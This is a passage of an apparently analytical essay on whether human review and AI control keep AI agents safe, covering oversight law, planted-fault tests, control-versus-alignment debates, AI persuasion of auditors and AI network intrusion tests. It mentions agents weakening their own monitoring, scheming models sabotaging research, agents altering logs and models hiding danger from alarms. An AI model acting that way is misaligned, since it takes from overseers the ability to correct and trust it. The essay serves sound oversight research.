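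The evaluators depend on the companies for access, so Charnock and colleagues propose agreeing the terms in advance and taking serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body. Without some such route, an evaluator who finds that human review isn't working can publish the finding but can't make the company act on it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. They must also assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and summarise those assessments for the state every quarter. They have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't specify how many agent sessions people must read or how many problems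 they must catch.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more direct about human oversight but applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. An agent that writes code inside an AI company will usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

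Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

A company could satisfy much of this on paper with a reviewer who lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and argues that companies should test whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, expertise and authority, instead of counting completed reviews.

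### Measurements that would show whether review still works

The most informative test would follow known bad cases through the whole system. Suppose a company plants 200 synthetic attacks among its agents' sessions, with these results:

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Flagged by the monitor | 180 | 90% |
| Shown to a person after filtering | 90 | 50% |
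| Recognised and escalated by that person | 54 | 60% |
| Escalated early enough to prevent the harm | 27 | 50% |

The company could truthfully announce that its monitor flags 90 per cent of attacks, though the whole system would have prevented only 13.5 per cent of them. The breakdown also shows that hiring more skilled reviewers would not stop the 90 attacks that the filters discarded.

GovAI recommends publishing most of these figures, along with the share of agent activity that monitors cover in each type of deployment and the time between an attack and its detection. As with planted faults, unrealistic attacks would make the company look better than it is.

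Other measurements could reveal a decline before it causes an incident. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the volume of AI-written changes against reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to agents' permissions. For instance, if exceptions doubled in six months and nobody removed any, the controls would probably be loosening even if every review looked fine. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the researchers propose giving full data to a designated auditor and publishing only summaries.

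Kasneci and Kasneci add the average time spent on each case and the rates at which reviewers overrule the AI or escalate. These measures are easy to collect but, like approval rates, ambiguous on their own, so they are more useful alongside planted faults. Reviewers who start spending half as long on each case may have become more efficient if they still find as many planted faults, but they are probably skimming if they find fewer.

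The detection rate of a small human review team is hard to measure quickly. If the team reads 50 transcripts a week and five are planted, the company will have 260 results after a year. With a detection rate near 60 per cent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, but the company will probably have replaced the model several times by then. It could instead give reviewers only planted transcripts for a week after each upgrade. That would produce 50 results and a margin of about 14 points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a gradual decline. Somebody else would also have to read that week's real cases.

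## At what capability level does the sociotechnical account of control stop holding?

A company that tested its reviewers after every model upgrade would probably eventually install a model whose work they could no longer check. Whether this would refute the sociotechnical account of control depends on what the account claims. It might claim only that analysts should treat control as a system of people, machines and procedures, or it might claim that a company's existing people and procedures will keep a particular model safe.

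### A method and a verdict

The method of analysing people and machines together can remain valid even if a model defeats the existing safeguards, just as structural engineering remains valid when an engineer uses it to calculate that a bridge will collapse under a heavier lorry.

In the earlier payroll example, the company's audit stopped 8 per cent of bad changes (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8). If a new agent makes only mistakes that none of the company's engineers can recognise, the detection rate falls to zero and the audit stops none of them. The calculation still works, and its result is a good reason for the company to cut the agent's permissions, release changes more slowly or keep the old agent.

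Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition that doesn't require people to be cleverer than the machine. Control takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety. People must also be able to change their goals, and the parts of the system must not work against each other.

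On this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The payroll company might no longer understand its tax module but still pay everyone correctly and be able to go back to last year's software. People can also lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues think this has long been possible.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They write this gap as a subtraction but warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the result can't serve as a universal safety threshold. The gap may widen without harm if the safeguards had plenty of margin, and it may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

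The method works only if somebody knows roughly what the AI might do and how that would appear in the logs. The safety-engineering analysis of AI companies' plans also assumed that agents were not trying to get around the controls. If nobody could list a system's possible actions, a diagram of its control loop might still be accurate, but it would provide little guidance beyond not deploying the system.

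### Limiting what AI may do

*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people can stay in control of AI without matching its abilities. It accepts that those abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but says they lead to loss of control only by giving AI systems power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to stop capability from turning into power. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can do this, so they concentrate on giving AI good aims.

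A highly capable payroll agent that can only propose changes to one folder has less power than a mediocre one that can pay wages. The controls proposed in the sociotechnical account include minimal permissions, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, monitoring and periodic audits. The account gives little weight to human approval of every action, because it removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer approves actions without properly checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

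They also think comparing AI with unaided people is misleading, because people can use AI too. In their view, AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with it. Speed is an exception, but people can still control a fast system by leaving the fast parts to narrow automated tools, as they do in a nuclear reactor.

The experiments on human judgement are evidence against part of the sociotechnical account. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. But those experiments mostly tested individuals on short tasks, whereas an institution can test a system for months, divide the work and keep several independent checks.

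Another part of the argument is that unsafe AI tends to fail commercially. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks. People also won't trust a system with important tasks until it has performed well on less important ones.

This works best when failures are easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do and companies have had less reason to fix it. A payroll software crash is like a car accident, because everyone knows about it by the end of the month. A subtle flaw in AI-written safety research is more like the harm from social media, or worse, since it may have no visible effect until someone relies on the research. A good record on earlier tasks shows only that people noticed few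 mistakes.

They wrote that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and called the rate of adoption a key measure to watch. Adoption inside AI companies has since become very fast, judging by the share of Anthropic's research that Claude now leads.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. But they say institutions need serious reform, and that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, is the most neglected defence. So they support the sociotechnical method without claiming that today's procedures are good enough.

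### Safety research that looks fine

Researchers in AI control mostly focus on a narrower range of models. They want to make early, very useful models safe to work with even if those models are misaligned, and then use them to help solve the safety problems of stronger ones. They think companies could do this without a fundamental breakthrough, and many say they don't expect their methods to work on superintelligence.

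John Wentworth objects in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that this leaves out most of the danger. He thinks models of roughly human ability probably won't kill everyone, but a later superintelligence probably will unless people solve some hard technical problems before building it. The most important thing about the earlier models is therefore whether their safety research is right.

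In the failure he considers most typical, a company asks a model to work out how to align a superintelligence, and the model, without scheming, produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. Nobody can test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking disaster, and the company's researchers, who have experience only with weaker systems, approve it. The company builds the stronger model, and the solution turns out to be wrong. If asked to criticise its own proposal, the model may produce arguments that convince these researchers, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution.

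Suppose one in ten of a model's safety proposals is sound, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the sound ones. If they recognise 60 per cent of the flawed ones, about 21 per cent of the proposals they approve will be sound:

0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.21

If they recognise only 10 per cent of the flawed ones, the figure is 10.5 per cent, hardly better than choosing at random. A monitor looking for deception wouldn't help, because the model hasn't deceived anyone.

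This is an even bigger problem for human audit than for AI control, because the reviewers would fail before a superintelligence existed. They would fail when checking the research written by the roughly human-level model, and the harm would come with its successor. Adding more generations of models between the two doesn't avoid this, since each generation has to solve the next one's safety problems and somebody has to check that it has.

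In a reply to Wentworth's essay, Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, accepts that it describes the main limits of control reasonably well, but he doesn't accept that control should therefore get less than about a fifth of safety research effort. He thinks stopping a scheming model from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile, and he counts getting useful research out of such a model as part of control. He also thinks control techniques would probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admits the phrase is vague.

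About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early models to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris doesn't. The incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring don't settle this, because nobody knows why the agents did it.

Wentworth's scenario is a judgement about what is most likely, not a measurement, and it depends on people failing to recognise bad research. So far they can recognise at least some of it. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. But it's easier to reject a poor paper than to find the one fatal flaw in an otherwise good one, so as the papers improve, this early success will become a worse guide to how well reviewers will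 do.

### Leike's doubts about the safety margin

Jan Leike's hope for a model "that we trust more than ourselves" depends on alignment. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, he answers no. He thinks a company might want control either so it can use a model it knows isn't aligned well enough, or as a second safeguard in case a model is less aligned than it believes.

The second safeguard seems sensible to him because a monitor is cheap and has almost no downside. He doubts that a company can safely rely on control to use a model it knows to be inadequate, because the company can't tell how much protection control provides. That depends on how good the model would be at defeating the safeguards if it tried. Testers can ask the model to try, but if it fails, they may have asked badly or overlooked a strategy. A monitor trained on people's judgements may also miss what those people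 would have missed.

Control stops justifying the use of an untrusted model once testers can no longer estimate what the model could do to get around the controls. This might happen before the model can defeat them. The payroll company's checker could still be catching 90 per cent of bad changes, but the company would have no good reason to believe that figure.

The same difficulty affects alignment, however. If testers can't tell how well a model would perform when trying to defeat a safeguard, they may not be able to tell whether it would try. Leike calls alignment the more lasting solution and says it's unclear how well control will scale to superhuman models. He is probably right on both points. But a company has to decide what to do with its current models before anyone has solved alignment, and refusing to use them is the only option that avoids the problems with both control and alignment.

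### Six human functions instead of one threshold

People use several methods to keep AI under control, and different capabilities defeat different methods. Yet all of these arguments use terms like "around human level" or "superintelligence", as though ability were a single quantity.

| What people have to do | What defeats it | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work | Mistakes of kinds the reviewers can't recognise | Fails in some subjects, but experts still reject AI-written research papers |
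| Choose what to check | Too much output, or bad work that looks ordinary | Staff at AI companies read a tiny share of agents' activity |
| Act in time | Speed | Failed in 2012 against a program with no AI |
| Resist persuasion | More claims than a reader can assess | AI out-persuades experts in text |
| Secure the systems | Finding a way through a well-defended network | Two models did this in a simulation |
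| Stop deployment | Dependence on the AI, or not knowing when to stop | No good measurement |

A system's intelligence doesn't determine which of these functions fail. An ordinary trading program was too fast for Knight Capital's staff. A chess program makes moves that no human can judge, but it's harmless because it can only play chess.

Reviewers are likely to lose the ability to judge a model's work one subject at a time. The payroll engineers might still be able to judge a database change several years after they can no longer judge tax calculations. Exact specifications, where they exist, can delay this loss, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the author becomes more capable.

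However capable an agent is, it can't influence which of its work gets reviewed if people draw a random sample on a system it can't reach. But it can produce more work than the sample can adequately cover. A monitor handles volume better, but a capable model can mislead it more easily. The company would do well to use both, so that no single capability defeats all its checks.

### Persuading the reviewer

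Auditors usually read an agent's explanation along with its work, and they may ask the agent questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled humans argue, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

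The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about a different topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Coaching hardly helped the debaters. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

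The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' usual length and speed, roughly 50 words every minute and a half. It then did as well as the coached debaters. Without that limit, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

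Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a danger, but they didn't test any auditors. Unlike their participants, an engineer can run the code. Persuasion is a much bigger threat when the reviewer can't judge the work directly and has only the agent's arguments.

The payroll company could limit each explanation to 50 words and forbid live discussion with the agent. That should remove some of the agent's advantage, but a skilled debater can still be persuasive in 50 words, and a short note may leave out something the reviewer needs.

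The effects fade, but too slowly to help an auditor, because an engineer needs to be persuaded for only a minute to approve a change. Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a voter may have mostly changed back by the next election.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

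This doesn't refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this type, since people often give to charity voluntarily and the cost is small. But the prediction wouldn't protect an auditor much even if it were true. Approving a change is usually in a tired reviewer's short-term interest, so the agent would only have to persuade the reviewer to do what they already wanted to do.

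### Keeping the AI inside its limits

Permissions, logs and off switches can make up for weak human judgement, but they are all computer systems that somebody has to secure. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the best model had barely broken into a small, weakly defended one. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the strongly defended network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

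GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. From its 12 runs, we can estimate with 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). Its median cost was $168 a run, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

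The institute got this result after switching off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

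Two of these limits matter less for human audit than for ordinary cybersecurity. The setup error makes the test less informative about criminals who start outside a company's network, but an AI agent working for the company already has some access to that network. And a company that can't assume its model will behave well needs to know what the model could do without its refusals. The missing security team still matters a lot, because a company that uses AI control would have people and monitors watching.

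The result is most troublesome for the strategy of limiting AI's power, since a permission restricts an agent only if the agent can't change it. If an agent could alter the logs, even an excellent reviewer might be reading a false record. In response to worries about hacking in general, Narayanan and Kapoor say that defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. That should help, provided the company finds and fixes them before giving the new model access.

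Existing safeguards therefore stop being enough at roughly the point where one model can both do work that reviewers can't judge and defeat the security that limits it. A company that can't judge an agent's work can still limit the damage with permissions, backups and slow releases. It can also survive some weakness in its security if reviewers would recognise what the agent was doing. The December result suggests that the best models may already be close to that point at companies with weak security. Nobody has shown that they have reached it at a company with a good security team.

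Even this level of AI capability depends on the company. The same model might be manageable at a bank with a large security team but unmanageable at a start-up that has given it the passwords to all its systems.

### What company thresholds measure

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities or tendencies in a model would call for more precautions. Chin and colleagues summarise how several of them deal with loss of control:

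| Company | What the framework considers |
|---|---|
| Meta | Failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee AI, with abilities that could cause them, such as doing AI research autonomously or recognising evaluations and monitors |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a model could undermine human control |
| NAVER | The model's capabilities, reassessed after major performance improvements |
| xAI | Tendencies such as deception and sycophancy |

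As Chin and colleagues describe them, none of these criteria depends on how well the company's reviewers perform. Meta's comes closest, because it starts from the company's ability to oversee its models, but its examples are still model abilities. A framework like this would be adequate if reviewers' performance depended only on the model.

That level depends on other factors, including the reviewers' skill and how much output each must cover. When a monitor chooses what the engineers read, the payroll company's audit catches 48 per cent of bad changes. If the engineers' skills decline until they recognise only 45 per cent of the bad changes they read, instead of 60, the audit catches 36 per cent. If their skills hold but output grows tenfold with the same staff, it catches 4.8 per cent. The model could be the same in all three cases, so a threshold based on its capabilities would not reflect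 either decline.

The company could add a rule based on its reviewers, such as allowing agents to release changes only while the whole audit catches at least 40 per cent of planted faults. Either decline would then trigger the rule. The company would have to base the figure on how much harm a missed fault could do, and 40 per cent would be far too low for an agent that could empty the company's bank account.

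It would also have to repeat the test often. ITPro reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI found the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in less than five. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five multiplies it by 5.3. AI may be improving faster at cybersecurity than at other subjects, but an annual test of reviewers could easily be out of date for most of the year.

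### Knowing when to stop

People can switch an AI off without understanding its work, but they still have to judge when to do so. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that people have to recognise a dangerous process while they can still intervene effectively.

Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous. A company's tests raise an alarm for 60 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. When there is an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 11 per cent:

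0.01 × 0.6 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11

An executive who stopped the model would be responding to a false alarm about eight times in nine. Stopping would still be right if the harm it could prevent was more than about nine times the loss from stopping. For a possible catastrophe, that's an easy decision in theory, but it would be harder to make after four false alarms.

Now suppose that more capable models are so good at appearing safe that dangerous ones set off the alarm no more often than safe ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 1 per cent, just as it was before the test. The executive still has the same authority, but the alarm gives no information about when to use it.

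The authority still has some use, because people can sometimes recognise that they can't tell whether a model's actions are dangerous. The company could make stopping the default and let a model run only while its reviewers keep passing tests with planted faults. The executive would then only have to recognise that the reviewers had failed a test, which is much easier than recognising a dangerous act and doesn't get harder as the model gets better at hiding. But planted faults are ones that somebody understands, so reviewers can pass every test and still miss a fault that nobody understands. The rule would therefore also have to limit how far the model's abilities may exceed those of the test designers.

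Stopping also has to remain practical. If the payroll company has used agents for five years and let its programmers go, switching the agents off means nobody gets paid. Its managers may then keep an agent running even after the reviewers fail their test. The company could prevent this by running one month's payroll without agents each year and keeping enough staff to do it. That would cost money every year, and a competitor that skipped it would look more efficient until it had to switch its own agents off.
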